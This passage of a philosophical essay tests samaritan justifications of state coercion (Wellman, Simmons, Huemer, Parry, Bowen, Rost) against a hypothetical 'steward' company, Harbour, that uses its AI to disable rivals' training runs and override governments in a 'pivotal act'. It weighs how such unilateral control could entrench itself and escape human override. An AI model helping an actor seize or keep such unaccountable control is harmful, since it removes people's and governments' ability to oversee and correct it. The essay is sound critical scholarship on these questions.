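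Another commenter went further than Alexander and thought that AGI organisations should take the option seriously earlier and build more of their strategy around it. The commenter argued that ruling it out means giving up in advance on every future in which the first AGI is very powerful, merely because the strategy sounds extreme. Nuclear weapons, the commenter pointed out, had also led governments to an extreme new strategy, deterrence by the threat of mutual destruction. This comparison gives a steward limited support, because deterrence works between rivals who can each destroy the other, whereas Harbour plans to be the only one with such power.

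The disagreement has continued in a different form. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Alexander's description of two camps in the AI safety movement. One wants to help the least irresponsible companies "win" the race, and the other wants to pause or ban AI research. Many people in the first camp may not want the winner to coerce the losers, but a company that won by a wide margin could find itself in Harbour's position.

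#### The virus that makes everyone immune

A critic in the discussion of Critch's post compared pivotal acts to an absurd plan for banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. The plan is to release a harmless virus designed to make people more willing to support a ban. Another commenter replied that a better comparison would be a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. The commenter thought that if it worked without technical problems, one should obviously release it, because approving and distributing it through the medical system would take at least a decade, and a great many people would die of viruses in the meantime.

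The example suits the samaritan argument. The peril is serious and, by stipulation, the virus harms nobody. Releasing it also meets the necessity condition, even though the medical system could eventually distribute it, because a gentler method that arrives too late would not rescue the people who die waiting. A steward could make the same argument against waiting for an AI treaty that governments might sign in fifteen years.

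But the example also leaves out most of what makes Harbour's case hard. The virus takes nothing from people that they would mind losing, except their say in what happens to their bodies, while Harbour destroys its rivals' work and bars them from starting again. Once the virus has spread, nobody has to guard it or enforce anything, and nobody gains power over anyone else. So the example supports at most what Harbour does over the weekend, and doesn't show whether Harbour may still be disabling training runs ten years later.

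The critic's virus would work by changing what people want. If Harbour used its AI to persuade the public to accept its control, it might avoid using force, but it would be much closer to the absurd proposal than to the attractive one.

Harbour's promise to hand over control has supporters too. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that because there is no competent worldwide effort to manage the arrival of AGI, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever can do it. He argued that they should end the danger first and then pass the larger questions about the future to a process that allows moral progress, without locking in anybody's present values.

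### Where the race resembles a state of nature, and where it doesn't

The three troubles Wellman finds in a state of nature all have counterparts in the AI race. Developers have no settled worldwide standard for how safe an AI must be before they train or release it, and sincere engineers may disagree about this, much as the baker and her neighbours disagree about the ruined bread. Nobody can reliably enforce a standard on every developer in every country. Each developer also does much of the judging of its own precautions, and has a fortune at stake. Fear makes these troubles worse, as it does among Wellman's armed neighbours.

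Wellman's state has to coerce nearly everyone in its territory, while Harbour has to coerce only the groups able to carry out a large training run. Most of the people it saves would hardly notice any force. Having so few participants in the race makes the coercion easier to defend but may also make it less necessary, because a handful of companies can meet, watch one another and agree on terms in a way that fifty million strangers can't. If Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build dangerous AI, an agreement among a few would no longer be enough, and Harbour's ban would have to reach many more people.

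The danger of the race is also a forecast. Wellman can point to places where the police suddenly vanished and crime followed, which is limited evidence but comes from real events. Nobody has seen an AI race end in a catastrophe for humanity, and Yudkowsky fears that nobody would survive the first one to learn from it. If he is right, we can't wait for evidence like Wellman's, but the same reasoning would let someone use force against a danger that doesn't exist if he is wrong.

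Finally, Wellman compares having a state with having none, but Harbour would act in a world that already has governments, police and courts, and it would be breaking their laws. One commenter on LessWrong expected every government on Earth to treat such a company as an enemy, so the company would have to defeat their armies, replace them or win them over. Wellman's own reasoning gives governments some cause for alarm. He rejects private protection agencies partly because armed bodies that each take their own client's side would fight, and Harbour would be another armed body, enforcing its own judgment about a race in which it competes.

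The reply is that states can't fully control the race either, because no government has authority over them. A laboratory in one country can endanger people in another who have no vote there and no court to appeal to. The case for a steward is stronger against a foreign rival than a domestic one, which the government they share could order to stop.

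## The view that rescue permits an act and gives no right to rule

One can agree that Beth may take Cathy's car and still deny that this justifies anything like a government. Beth must return the car once Amy is in hospital, and she never gains a right to tell Cathy how to drive it. If a state's permission to coerce comes from the samaritan principle, it should presumably have similar limits, and so should the permission of a steward who ends an AI race.

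### Justifying a state and ruling a person

Simmons thinks many political philosophers conflate the question of whether it is good to have states of a certain kind with the question of whether a particular state has the right to rule a particular person.

Simmons writes that settling the first question requires answering the anarchist, who thinks that states always do wrong or always leave people worse off than they would be without one. It is enough to show that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than any feasible life without a state. He calls this justifying the state. He thinks nobody could justify every state, because having no state is better than living under a cruel tyrant whom nobody can challenge.

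The second question depends on what has happened between the state and the person. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing. Simmons points out that if somebody imposed such a state on a people by force, it would have no right to rule them by Nozick's own standards, even though he considered that kind of state justified.

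In the same way, everybody might agree that the world needs a body to prevent dangerous training runs. That would justify having such a body, but it wouldn't show that Harbour is that body, or that an engineer in another country owes it obedience. Becoming popular wouldn't give Harbour a right to rule either. Simmons rejects the view, common among social scientists, that a state is legitimate if its subjects believe it is, since a state could then gain legitimacy by indoctrinating them.

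Wellman can answer that he claims only a permission to coerce. Simmons counts this among the weaker notions of legitimacy, because it gives nobody else a corresponding duty. A boxer has this sort of liberty, since he may hit his opponent but the opponent has no duty to stand still. So if Harbour disables a rival's run, the rival does not wrong Harbour by defending itself better next time.

Renzo reports that Simmons, in his half of the book he wrote with Wellman, disputes Wellman's claim that states impose only reasonable costs. Simmons also presses the particularity requirement, that a theory must explain why people owe compliance to one particular body rather than another doing the same good. A general duty to promote justice gives us reason to support every just state, and the one that needs our taxes most may be abroad. Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons’ Critique of Natural Duty Approaches*,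 agrees that Wellman's defence has flaws, but rejects some of Simmons's objections and argues that others have limited force.

The AI case also raises a difficulty for Simmons. He says that people may decline to join even an arrangement essential to others' well-being, provided it can succeed without them. A country can nearly always do without one citizen, but a ban on dangerous training runs can't succeed without every leading developer. So his argument doesn't permit a leading developer to stay out.

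Simmons still denies that an institution may coerce unwilling people merely because it would collapse without them. Immanuel Kant held that someone living beside me outside any common law robs me of security just by being there. Simmons replies that a person who openly refuses to join a secure society but respects its members' rights is only a minor threat to it. This is a good defense of a hermit but a poor defense of a company whose next training run might kill everybody, because such a company does much more than decline to join. But then the reason for stopping the company is the danger it creates, and that would not give whoever stops it any say over what the company does with its other computers.

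### The lifeboat

Michael Huemer, another libertarian philosopher, argues that no state has authority. In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, Huemer (2025) imagines a crowded lifeboat that is taking on water. Too few passengers are willing to bail, and persuasion has failed. He thinks you may order them to bail at gunpoint. This looks like a defence of government, with the gun standing for the police and the sinking boat for chaos.

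Huemer accepts the comparison but limits what you may do with the gun. You may use only as much force as it takes to keep the boat afloat. You may not take money from some passengers to give to others, or tell people what to eat. Practical Ethics' *Government is good for you so do what you're told* (2013) adds that you may not stop a man eating crisps for the sake of his heart, or confiscate people's belongings because you think they would make a nice sculpture.

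In Huemer's lifeboat example, the other passengers have no duty to obey an order just because you gave it, even if you were the one who got the bailing started. If you tell them to scoop water into the boat, they should ignore you. In a passage from his 2013 book reprinted by Econlib, an economics website, Huemer says that you need a correct or at least well-justified plan for saving the boat, and that the benefits you expect from imposing it must be very large and much larger than the harms. Applied to the state, this would leave it with few powers. It may take what it needs to prevent disaster, but "may not take a little extra to buy itself something nice".

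Harbour arguably benefits from exempting its own training from the ban. The exemption may be part of the rescue if Harbour must keep improving its system to detect new runs. But if it could enforce the ban with the system it already has, it is using an emergency to get rid of its competitors, and Huemer's principle doesn't permit that part of the plan. An outsider could test this by asking Harbour to stop training too.

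Huemer also denies that the person with the gun is special, since anyone on board may force the others to bail. Practical Ethics makes the same point about states. Even if some benefits require coercion, it doesn't follow that only one agent may coerce. Harbour could therefore enforce a ban without having the exclusive right to do so. If its own run became dangerous, someone else would be entitled to stop Harbour on the same grounds. This leaves open what should happen when several would-be rescuers get in each other's way.

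A reader of Huemer's essay objected that he has no principled limit on when coercion is justified. If you may point a gun at the passengers, the reader asked, why may you not force a doctor to perform an operation you can't afford, or take money from one stranger to feed another who is starving? Huemer had answered a similar complaint in 2013, when a reader of the Econlib post found phrases like "sufficiently large" too vague. He replied that nobody has a precise threshold, but that his view still rules things out. For example, it would be false if we thought it acceptable to violate someone's rights to prevent a harm only slightly worse than the violation.

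I think the objection shows that permissions of this kind may be more common than Huemer would like, but it doesn't turn them into a right to rule. A person who is often at the scene of an emergency may coerce people often, but she needs a good enough reason each time. A ruler, by contrast, is supposed to be owed obedience even when his reasons are bad.

### Wellman's reply: a danger that doesn't go away

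Beth's permission ends when Amy's seizure does, within hours. Wellman can reply that the dangers of life without a state would return as soon as the state stopped working, so its coercion has to continue. The state is like someone bailing out a boat with a permanent leak. In a passage that Renzo quotes, Wellman calls these dangers "fundamentally a coordination problem", which people can solve only by generally complying with one authoritative set of rules.

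Rescues can take a long time. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a child in a pond whose mother is alone and starving. If the rescuer only pulls the child out, it will die on the bank within hours, and both mother and child will need long-term food and medical care. The rescuer takes on the commitment to keep helping, but nobody would say that she may therefore run the mother's life.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* casts doubt on whether Wellman may extend the idea of rescue this far. It lists his theory among arguments that start from the drowning child and move on to cases that aren't literally rescues. It argues that the duty of rescue arises from a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. Most of us think that a relief worker hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine must stop to save a drowning child, even though he will miss the plane, the relief operation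 will stall without him, and more people may die as a result. So the duty can't simply be a duty to prevent as much harm as possible.

If this is right, it weakens Wellman's account of duty more than his account of permission. Beth would seem to be allowed to take the car even if she had heard about Amy's seizure by telephone. The article also accepts some coercion. If you can't swim, and a strong swimmer is watching someone drown, you may threaten to throw his expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. You might even throw in the lens to show you are serious. Once he is in the water, you may no longer interfere with his camera.

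Renzo's argument supports Wellman's reply better than the pond example does. In *Natural Duties and Political Authority*, a symposium post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he answers Huemer by changing the boat example. In his version the boat isn't leaking, but nobody on board can swim and they have to row to land. They will get nowhere by simply rowing as hard as they can, because they also have to choose a direction, a stroke and a rota for resting. There are several reasonable ways to do each, and even conscientious people will disagree about which is best. Somebody has to settle it, so Renzo thinks that Bob, whom the others have put in charge, has real authority over how they row.

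Bob's authority is limited to his task. If he orders the passengers to dance for him or to give fifty dollars to a friend who helped him get elected, they may ignore him, just as you may ignore your boss's views on whom you should date. But if he picks a route that turns out to be longer than necessary, Renzo thinks they should still follow it, because no authority is infallible and a crew that obeyed only perfect orders would never reach land. Huemer finds this unconvincing. He says we also expect big companies to make mistakes, but we don't conclude that they have a right to make a reasonable number of them.

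In the Harbour case, the weekend resembles the boat that needs bailing, because everybody can see what stopping a training run means and nobody needs a committee to do it. From Monday on, the case resembles the boat that needs rowing, because somebody has to decide how large a "large" run is, whether a run for predicting the weather counts, and what a developer must do to get an exemption. Each question has several reasonable answers, and the ban can't work until somebody chooses among them.

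Suppose Harbour wrongly disables a harmless weather model. If Huemer is right, Harbour had no permission to do this, and the owner may get round the block if she can. If Renzo's view applied, she should put up with the mistake and appeal. But it is doubtful that it applies, because the passengers had put Bob in charge and nobody had put Harbour in charge. The need for a decision is a reason to have somebody who decides, but it doesn't follow that this should be the first person able to use force.

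### Knowing best

Even if Harbour understands the danger better than anyone else, that doesn't give it the right to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why using an idea from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer legitimate authority from superior knowledge. Your doctor knows more about your blood pressure than you do, and you would probably be wise to listen to her, but she can't order you to go running.

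This holds even if Harbour is right about everything. Critics of rule by experts often say that experts are less reliable than they think, but Rost notes that one can reject such rule without that claim. Being right may still matter to whether an act is permitted. Huemer's passenger needs a well-justified plan, and someone who understands boats is more likely to have one. So expertise can help Harbour show that it may stop a particular run, but not that people must obey it because it is Harbour.

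Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers Harbour a better justification. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people to act on reasons they already have. Developers already have reason not to kill everyone, so if obeying Harbour helps them to avoid it, perhaps they should obey. Rost points out that Raz restricts this to cases where the people under an authority can judge its performance for themselves. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. But if Harbour's ban succeeds, no catastrophe occurs, and none would have occurred if there had never been any danger. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that Harbour's judgment was good, even if it was.

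### Usurpers and the meaning of "peril"

Allen Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), objects that Wellman's theory has no condition against usurping a legitimate government. For example, a general might overthrow a decent elected government and then keep the peace just as well as it did. Nobody needed him before the coup, but now only he can prevent chaos. If his taxes are moderate too, all three of Wellman's claims seem to be true of his rule. Buchanan therefore wants to add the condition that whoever holds political power must not have got it by wrongfully removing a legitimate holder.

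Wellman could recover part of this from the necessity condition. If the elected government can return, and the general can keep order until it does, then he doesn't need to stay on. But this only works while there is a government to bring back. The longer the general stays, the fewer people remain who could replace him, and the stronger his claim that he must stay becomes.

This objection applies to Harbour even though there is no world government for it to replace, because Harbour can overrule national governments. If a government has inspected a laboratory in its own country and licensed a run, Harbour overrules that government when it disables the run. After a few years, Harbour could also use something like the general's excuse. Regulators will have let their inspectors go because Harbour does the work, and it could then truthfully say that nobody else is able to enforce the ban. A condition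 against usurping would have to cover this slower process as well as the coup.

Buchanan's other objection concerns the word "peril". If Wellman means physical danger, his theory justifies police, courts and defence, but not much else that modern states do. If he widens the word to cover the loss of a whole list of rights, he has to explain which rights are on the list and why. His justification would then rest mostly on that explanation rather than on the idea of rescuing someone. The theory would lose much of its attraction, because almost everybody already accepts the car case but almost nobody already accepts a particular list of rights.

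Wellman has said that he would settle for a minimal state if the only alternative were philosophical anarchism. Renzo argues that the samaritan principle commits Wellman to more than that, because hunger and disease are perils too. If a state can relieve some of them at a reasonable cost to its taxpayers, the principle permits it to use coercion to do so, just as it permits a police force. And there is no obvious reason why the help should go mainly to the state's own citizens. If Beth is a doctor with one free seat, and must choose between Amy, who will survive a delay, and a stranger who won't, then under the principle she should take the stranger. States don't distribute help this way, and most people don't want them to.

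Harbour fits this impartial principle better than Italy does, because it has no citizens and claims to act for everyone. But the same impartiality creates a problem. If peril means a danger to life, there are many perils besides an AI catastrophe. Perhaps Harbour's system could also stop a war by disabling both armies' computers, or end a famine by taking control of a port. Each of these might be a rescue that imposes only a reasonable burden, in which case the samaritan principle would permit it. Someone who wants Harbour to intervene only in training runs needs a reason that the samaritan principle doesn't provide.

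### From one act to a government

Critics of pivotal acts fear that a worldwide ban on training runs would grow into a world government. This might happen even if Harbour has no wish for power. To enforce the ban, Harbour has to know where the large runs are, which means watching data centres and probably chip sales. As methods improve, smaller runs become dangerous, so the limit has to come down and the ban covers more people. Some of them will say that their run is harmless, and someone will have to judge their cases. Governments will object to this on their own territory, and Harbour will have to overpower them or reach terms with them.

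By now Harbour makes rules, enforces them and decides disputes about them, the three functions that Wellman thinks only a state can perform. But Harbour performs them for a single subject, and a body that only decides who may train AI is much less like a state than one that also sets taxes and runs schools. Rost describes how task-specific authorities, such as central banks, already hold power that voters never directly gave them. This remains tolerable because a legislature appoints a central bank, can see roughly what it is doing and can take the power back.

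Whether a narrow authority stays narrow depends partly on how capable it is. Rost considers an artificial superintelligence with a limited governing role, and argues that if it were better than any human institution at every task, there would always be pressure to extend its mandate, because giving it one more task would always look efficient. Harbour as I have described it is a company with a system for finding and stopping training runs, so the pressure would be weaker. But a company that is a year ahead and still training is unlikely to stay that limited.

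So I don't think the growth is inevitable, but the permission for the weekend doesn't cover it. Each step needs its own case that the danger is still serious, that watching chip sales is necessary to avert it, and that nobody has a gentler way. A steward that has to keep making this case is still in the position of the passenger with the gun. Harbour starts claiming a right to rule when it expects obedience without making the case, punishes people for trying to provide the same protection themselves, or uses its control of computers to get something else it wants.

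Such a list leaves another difficulty. Philip Pettit, whose work Rost discusses, thinks that people are unfree if somebody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not she ever uses it. On this view, Harbour could interfere only with dangerous runs and still dominate everyone else, because it could do otherwise tomorrow and nobody could stop it. The samaritan principle is a test of whether each use of force is permissible, and it gives much less guidance about the power to use force that remains afterwards.

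### When the permission ends

Beth can easily tell when to return the car. Harbour's permission would most clearly end if safety research caught up, so that others could train large systems without a serious risk of catastrophe. It would also end if a gentler option became available, such as a treaty that governments could enforce, just as Beth's would end if a taxi pulled up while she was starting the engine. Finally, it would end if Harbour's plan stopped being well-justified, for instance if new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than people had believed. Similarly, someone who took a car because she honestly mistook a faint for a seizure should turn round when the patient sits up.

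The danger may fade without ever disappearing. In the invented table of two developers, the chance of catastrophe is still 2% when both are careful. Harbour could cite that 2% forever as a reason to keep control. But it intervened because of the race, and it can't keep control merely because of a risk that careful developers would also have run. If Harbour thinks 2% is itself too high, it needs a new argument for a new and much longer rescue.

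Harbour also said that it would hand over control to a body fit to take it, but Harbour itself would decide which body is fit. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. Rost requires that identifiable human institutions have the authority to override or dissolve such an arrangement, and that they be able to use that authority with the capabilities they have. Harbour fails this requirement badly at first, since its whole advantage is that nobody can stop it.

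Harbour could address this by publishing its evidence for disabling each run, giving outsiders the means to switch its system off, and setting a date on which the ban ends unless somebody else renews it. If it refused all of these without a good reason, we would have grounds to doubt that it was only rescuing people, although a real danger might still justify stopping a particular run. The steward's supporters might fairly worry that an off switch could fall into the wrong hands, but if Harbour never finds anyone it trusts with the switch, its promise to give up control means nothing.

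### A duty to disobey

If the permission ends and Harbour goes on coercing, developers may ignore the ban so long as they don't put others in danger. Candice Delmas's *Samaritanism and Civil Disobedience* (2014) suggests that people may sometimes have to do more than ignore it, since it argues that samaritan duties can require people to disobey the law. Wellman uses the peril of others to explain why we must obey. But when a state leaves people in peril, or puts them there, the same concern for them can count against obeying.

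Simmons mentions residents of dangerous inner-city "war zones" who get little from a state that is tolerably just on the whole. If the law forbade their neighbours to shelter them, the neighbours could hardly cite the samaritan principle as their reason for complying. Renzo's example of a man who evades taxes to save lives abroad raises a similar problem, though he cheats in secret, whereas civil disobedience is normally public and meant to change people's minds.

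In the AI race this can work for or against a steward. An engineer whose government orders her to keep training a system that she has good reason to think will kill people may have a duty to refuse, even if refusing is a crime. A researcher under Harbour's ban might have a duty to break it if a forbidden run were safe and were the only way to find a treatment in time to save patients' lives. Harbour would say that it can better judge whether the run is safe, and it might be right. But the researcher would be appealing to the same principle that Harbour used when it broke the law to stop the race, so Harbour would have to answer her with evidence about the run and couldn't simply tell her to obey.

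## The view that people may refuse to be rescued

In the story of the commandeered car, Amy presumably wants to go to hospital. Suppose instead that she is conscious, understands that she may die, and tells Beth to leave her alone. Beth may then have no right to drive her anywhere. If people can refuse rescue in this way, a steward who ends an AI race has to justify itself to everybody who would rather it hadn't, including people who never train an AI.

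### Vicky's refusal

A simple case shows why many philosophers take refusal seriously. In *Intervention and Consent*, a chapter on the ethics of humanitarian war, Parry (2025) imagines that Angie is unjustly attacking Vicky. Robert, a passer-by, could use force to protect Vicky, but she is thinking clearly and tells him not to. Many people think it would be wrong for him to go ahead. Vicky might refuse because she is a pacifist or has a troubled history with Robert. He may have practical reasons to listen to her, since she probably knows Angie better than he does and could get in his way. But Parry thinks the main reason not to intervene is that Vicky has the final say over whether and how others defend her life.

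A refusal does not count if it rests on lies or threats. Parry also doubts that North Koreans could forbid a rescue if they refused it only because they believed the Kim dynasty had a divine right to rule them. Silence does not count as refusal. Doctors may, for example, give blood to an unconscious patient unless he has a refusal tattooed on his body. This helps a steward, because most of the world's eight billion people have never said whether they want anyone to stop an AI race.

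Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) argues that Vicky's refusal can affect what Robert may do to Angie, even though Angie has lost her usual right against force by attacking someone. On his account, Robert still needs a positive reason to hurt Angie, and that reason is the good it would do Vicky. Parry thinks people control whether others may use their good as a reason, much as they control who may use their car. Once Vicky refuses, Robert can't count the benefit to her.

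Parry supports this with two hospital cases. In the first, Bob will die without a medicine that his religion forbids, and a doctor saves him by pumping it into his room as a gas. This clearly wrongs Bob. In the second, Bob only has a slipped disc, but Dave, in the next bed, wants the gas and needs it to escape a lifelong disabling illness, and there is no time to move either of them. Bob again breathes the gas against his will, and the benefit is smaller than saving a life, but Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to fill the ward because the doctor is now acting for Dave.

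Robert might say that he wants to prevent an injustice, whatever Vicky wants, or that he is acting for the sake of Angie, the attacker. Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that defenders may act partly to keep an attacker from doing something that would morally defile him. Parry accepts that there may be such reasons but thinks they are too weak to justify killing. Suppose two rocks are falling from a cliff and Betty can vaporise only one. The wind dislodged one rock, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A villain pushed the other, which will kill one person. Parry thinks Betty should destroy the rock the wind dislodged, even though this lets a murder happen.

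Parry allows that preventing injustice might justify spraining an attacker's wrist. This exception matters more for Harbour than for Robert, because disabling a rival's training run is more like spraining a wrist than killing someone. So Harbour might be permitted to do it even if everyone in danger had refused. But the exception covers only the rivals' losses, not the losses of other people who would wait longer for new medicines.

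### When a group disagrees

Members of a group may disagree about whether to refuse rescue. Parry asks what should happen if a state is considering a war to protect an ethnic group abroad, and 70% of the group approve while 30% protest. One appealing answer is to let the majority decide.

Wellman rejected this answer in a 2008 article with Andrew Altman, and Parry adapts an example of theirs. A kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group, and Rachel can save them by shooting him. One of the five wants her to shoot, but the other four refuse because they are committed to nonviolence. Most people think Rachel may shoot. Altman and Wellman find it "dubious" that a group has "this type of normative dominion over its members".

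The dominant view among philosophers is that refusal can forbid a rescue only if all the victims refuse. This hardly limits rescuers in practice, since any large population includes people who want help and small children who can't refuse it.

Parry agrees that Rachel may shoot, but because saving one willing person is reason enough to shoot a kidnapper. She doesn't need to count the other four. Their refusals could matter if she also had to harm somebody innocent. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people in it, and a rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose too, for illustration, that one may kill a bystander as a side effect only if this saves at least five people. The rescuer may throw the grenade if none of the five refuses. If four refuse, she may not, because only one person's rescue would count in favour of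 throwing it.

If one passenger, Rafi, refuses to be rescued because he is committed to nonviolence, the rescuer can count only four lives. That is too few to justify the rescue, so she is not permitted to save any of the four.

Parry argues that Rafi need not consent, even though he would lose nothing by consenting and would save four others. In Parry's analogy, a runaway trolley will kill four people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill a bystander. Again, diverting it is permissible only to save five. Barry happens to be crossing the main track. If he stays there, he will be the fifth person in danger, and diverting the trolley will be permissible. But nobody thinks he has any reason to stay. The claims of the four have already been weighed against the bystander's and found insufficient, so they can't also give Barry a reason to make the diversion permissible.

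The comparison isn't perfect, because Barry saves his own life by stepping off, while Rafi will die in the lift if nobody throws the grenade. But Rafi's refusal saves the bystander, and Parry thinks that, if anything, the bystander's claim gives Rafi a reason to refuse.

### Refusing a risk

People who aren't pacifists may also have reasons to refuse rescue. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Bowen (2021) describes people who live under a tyrant, without political freedom and at risk of poverty, but whose lives are fairly stable if they obey the law. A war to free them might destroy their homes and kill their families. Two of them could agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

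Bowen agrees with Parry that when someone refuses to be rescued, the rescuer may no longer count the benefit to her. He adds that by refusing, she keeps her right not to be put at risk. He disagrees with Parry's suggestion that a rescuer can, in a sense, treat refusers as if they did not exist, because the rescue may kill them.

This affects how a rescue may be carried out. Suppose a river is sweeping a woman towards a waterfall. A passer-by can pull her out in a way that breaks her arm, or in a way that dislocates his own shoulder. He may plausibly choose the first, because she would otherwise die and so has no complaint about the arm. Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to war, and think soldiers may protect themselves by fighting in ways that put more risk on the civilians they have come to save, as long as those civilians can still expect to be better off.

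Bowen accepts this only for civilians who consent. Those who refused have a complaint, because they would rather the soldiers had not come, and he thinks rescuers must treat them as bystanders. In his example, 80% of a persecuted population welcome an intervention and mostly live in cities, while the 20% who refuse it mostly live in the mountains. Pilots who fly high are safer from anti-aircraft fire, but their bombs kill more civilians. Bowen thinks they may fly higher over the cities than over the mountains, where they must take as much care as they would over a neutral country that gains nothing from the war.

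Someone could exploit this by refusing rescue just so that the pilots will be more careful, knowing that the war will go ahead anyway. Bowen thinks this would be wrong but that the refusal would still count, much as a vote counts when someone casts it for a bad reason.

Suppose Harbour could stop a run either by cutting power to a whole district, at no risk to itself, or by sending its own staff into the data centre, where guards might shoot them. If Bowen is right, Harbour may put more of the risk on residents who want the race stopped than on those who don't. A power cut would affect both groups, so Harbour could not justify it to the second group simply by telling them that they would be safer overall.

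### Coercing each person for the sake of the others

Wellman gives refusals some weight too. He says an investment company may not take control of his life savings without his permission just because it would manage them well. But he justifies coercing each person by the danger to the others, so Carolyn's refusal doesn't settle whether Alice and Beth may be rescued.

This reasoning lets the doctor fill the ward for Dave's sake. On Parry's view too, Carolyn's refusal removes only the benefit to Carolyn, so his view is closer to Wellman's than it first appears. When billions of people are in danger, even many millions of refusals might make no difference unless the rescue is very risky.

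Wellman's answer faces a problem if everyone refuses. The state would then coerce Alice to give Beth a benefit that Beth has refused, and vice versa. The samaritan principle requires only that the victim be in serious peril, so read literally it would permit this. But then it would override the same right to choose that Wellman defends against the investment company. He could avoid this by not counting the peril of people who refuse rescue, which would bring him even closer to Parry.

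A refusal may also make coercion harder to justify. Benefits that a person has refused, like the unwanted seat on the bus, can hardly make up for what the state takes from her. So whatever the limit on what a steward may take, someone who refuses the rescue would reach it sooner.

Some people would also accept a greater risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Suppose Nadia has an illness that will kill her within three years. If the race continues, she has one chance in four of a cure in time, and if it stops she has none. Even allowing for a 20% chance of catastrophe, she has a 20% chance of surviving if the race continues, so it is rational for her to want it to. Unlike Vicky, who turned down help, Nadia objects that the steward would take away her only chance of surviving.

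Nadia can't accept the risk only for herself, because the same catastrophe would kill her neighbours. If she wanted to try an untested drug, stopping her for her own good would be paternalistic. Letting the race continue is more like testing the drug by putting it in the town's water. Here Wellman's answer seems right, and the steward may stop the race for the neighbours' sake. But the steward should not tell Nadia that it is rescuing her, and it may owe her something for what she loses.

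### The race did not ask anyone either

A steward can raise the objection about refusal against the developers too, because some of the people they endanger have refused to be put at risk. Bowen holds that one ordinarily may not put someone at risk against her competent refusal, even if she can expect to gain from the risk. If so, a developer can't justify endangering an objector by pointing to the cures she will later enjoy.

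Parry's account of protest supports this view. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British government argued that the war would help protect people in Britain. Protesters replied "Not in My Name!" Parry suggests that, besides voicing an opinion, they may have been refusing this protection, which would have stopped the government from using their safety to justify the war. Similarly, people who publicly oppose an AI race may be refusing their share of the benefits that developers promise to humanity.

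So if a steward leaves the race alone, the developers still override people's refusals, but the steward does not. This difference matters to anyone who thinks wronging people is worse than failing to stop someone else from wronging them. Angie's attack was wrong from the start, but that did not settle whether Robert could step in. Unlike Vicky, though, the people who object to the race want help.

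The developers have a weak claim to refuse rescue on everyone's behalf. Parry reports the argument that wrongdoers should have no say in whether others stop them, since otherwise a majority could persecute a minority and veto its rescue. Some would extend this to people who support the wrong or profit from it. A steward should be wary of that extension because it could disqualify nearly everyone who disagrees with the steward, including people like Nadia, who wants the race to continue but isn't running it.

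### A hundred people on an island

Suppose that a hundred people live on an island and two laboratories on the mainland are racing. An accident would kill all the islanders and nobody else. As in the invented table, the race raises the chance of an accident from 2% to 20%, so stopping it would prevent 18 deaths on average. Seventy islanders want it stopped. The other 30 have competently refused rescue because they want the laboratories' discoveries sooner, though none of them would die from waiting. Under the same illustrative rule as before, one may cause an innocent death only to prevent at least five.

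First, suppose that a steward can disable the laboratories' computers without endangering anyone. Only a rule that gave each islander a veto would forbid this, and Vicky's case doesn't support such a rule, because she was the only victim. A majority wants the rescue, and on the dominant view one willing islander would be enough. Parry can count 12.6 expected deaths prevented (18% of 70 lives), which is ample. Bowen can agree, since the 30 face no new danger. Wellman would permit it if the wait is a reasonable burden.

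Suppose that stopping the race would endanger 3,000 people in a mainland town and kill three of them on average. If all the islanders count, the rescue prevents six deaths for each one it causes, so it passes under majority rule and on the dominant view. Parry counts only the 70, which gives 4.2 to one, so he would forbid it, as would Bowen. The steward would need at least 84 willing islanders. Wellman would ask whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is an unreasonable burden to put on each person in the town, and the answer doesn't depend on how many islanders refuse.

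Finally, suppose that the rescue endangers nobody in the town but gives each islander a 10% chance of death. Each islander's total risk still falls, from 20% to about 12%. Majority rule and the dominant view would again permit the rescue. So would Parry's suggestion of treating refusers as if they did not exist, if we take it literally, because the other 70 all want it. Bowen would forbid it, because he would count the 30 refusers as bystanders, and on average the rescue would kill three of them while preventing only about 5.6 deaths among the 70. If the added risk were 1%, the rescue would prevent nearly 40 deaths among the willing for each one it caused among the refusers, and Bowen could permit it. Wellman would have to decide whether a 10% risk is an unreasonable burden on someone who never wanted the rescue.

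A worldwide AI race is most like this last case, because no town is outside the danger. Almost anyone harmed by a rescue would also be someone the steward was trying to save, so whether refusers count as bystanders could matter a great deal.

The laboratories fail the same test. Their race causes 12.6 expected deaths among the 70 who object to it. Even if it were certain to save all 30 who want it, it would save fewer than 2.5 lives for each one lost. So in the last case the laboratories may not race, and the steward may not stop them by this method. Bowen accepts that people who want help may sometimes have to go without it because the rescue would put too many others at risk. Altman and Wellman would object that 30 people are then deciding the fate of 70. But if the steward went ahead, the 70 would be deciding the fate of the 30, some of whom would probably die as a result.

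### Stopping first and asking afterwards

The steward in the example knows what everyone wants, but Harbour hasn't asked them. Even for a vote, someone would have to decide who may take part. In Parry's example of a salary cap for British footballers, fans of the richest clubs might reject the cap, football fans as a whole might support it, and the British public might reject it. A vote on Harbour's ban could also turn out differently in the countries with leading AI companies than in the rest of the world.

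Parry suggests that the standard of consent might depend on the kind of rescue. If the danger is extreme, and the rescue is limited and puts few people at risk, perhaps it is enough that people do not overwhelmingly refuse. Interveners who mean to stay and build institutions may need explicit consent. Harbour's weekend is closer to the first case, and its ban is closer to the second.

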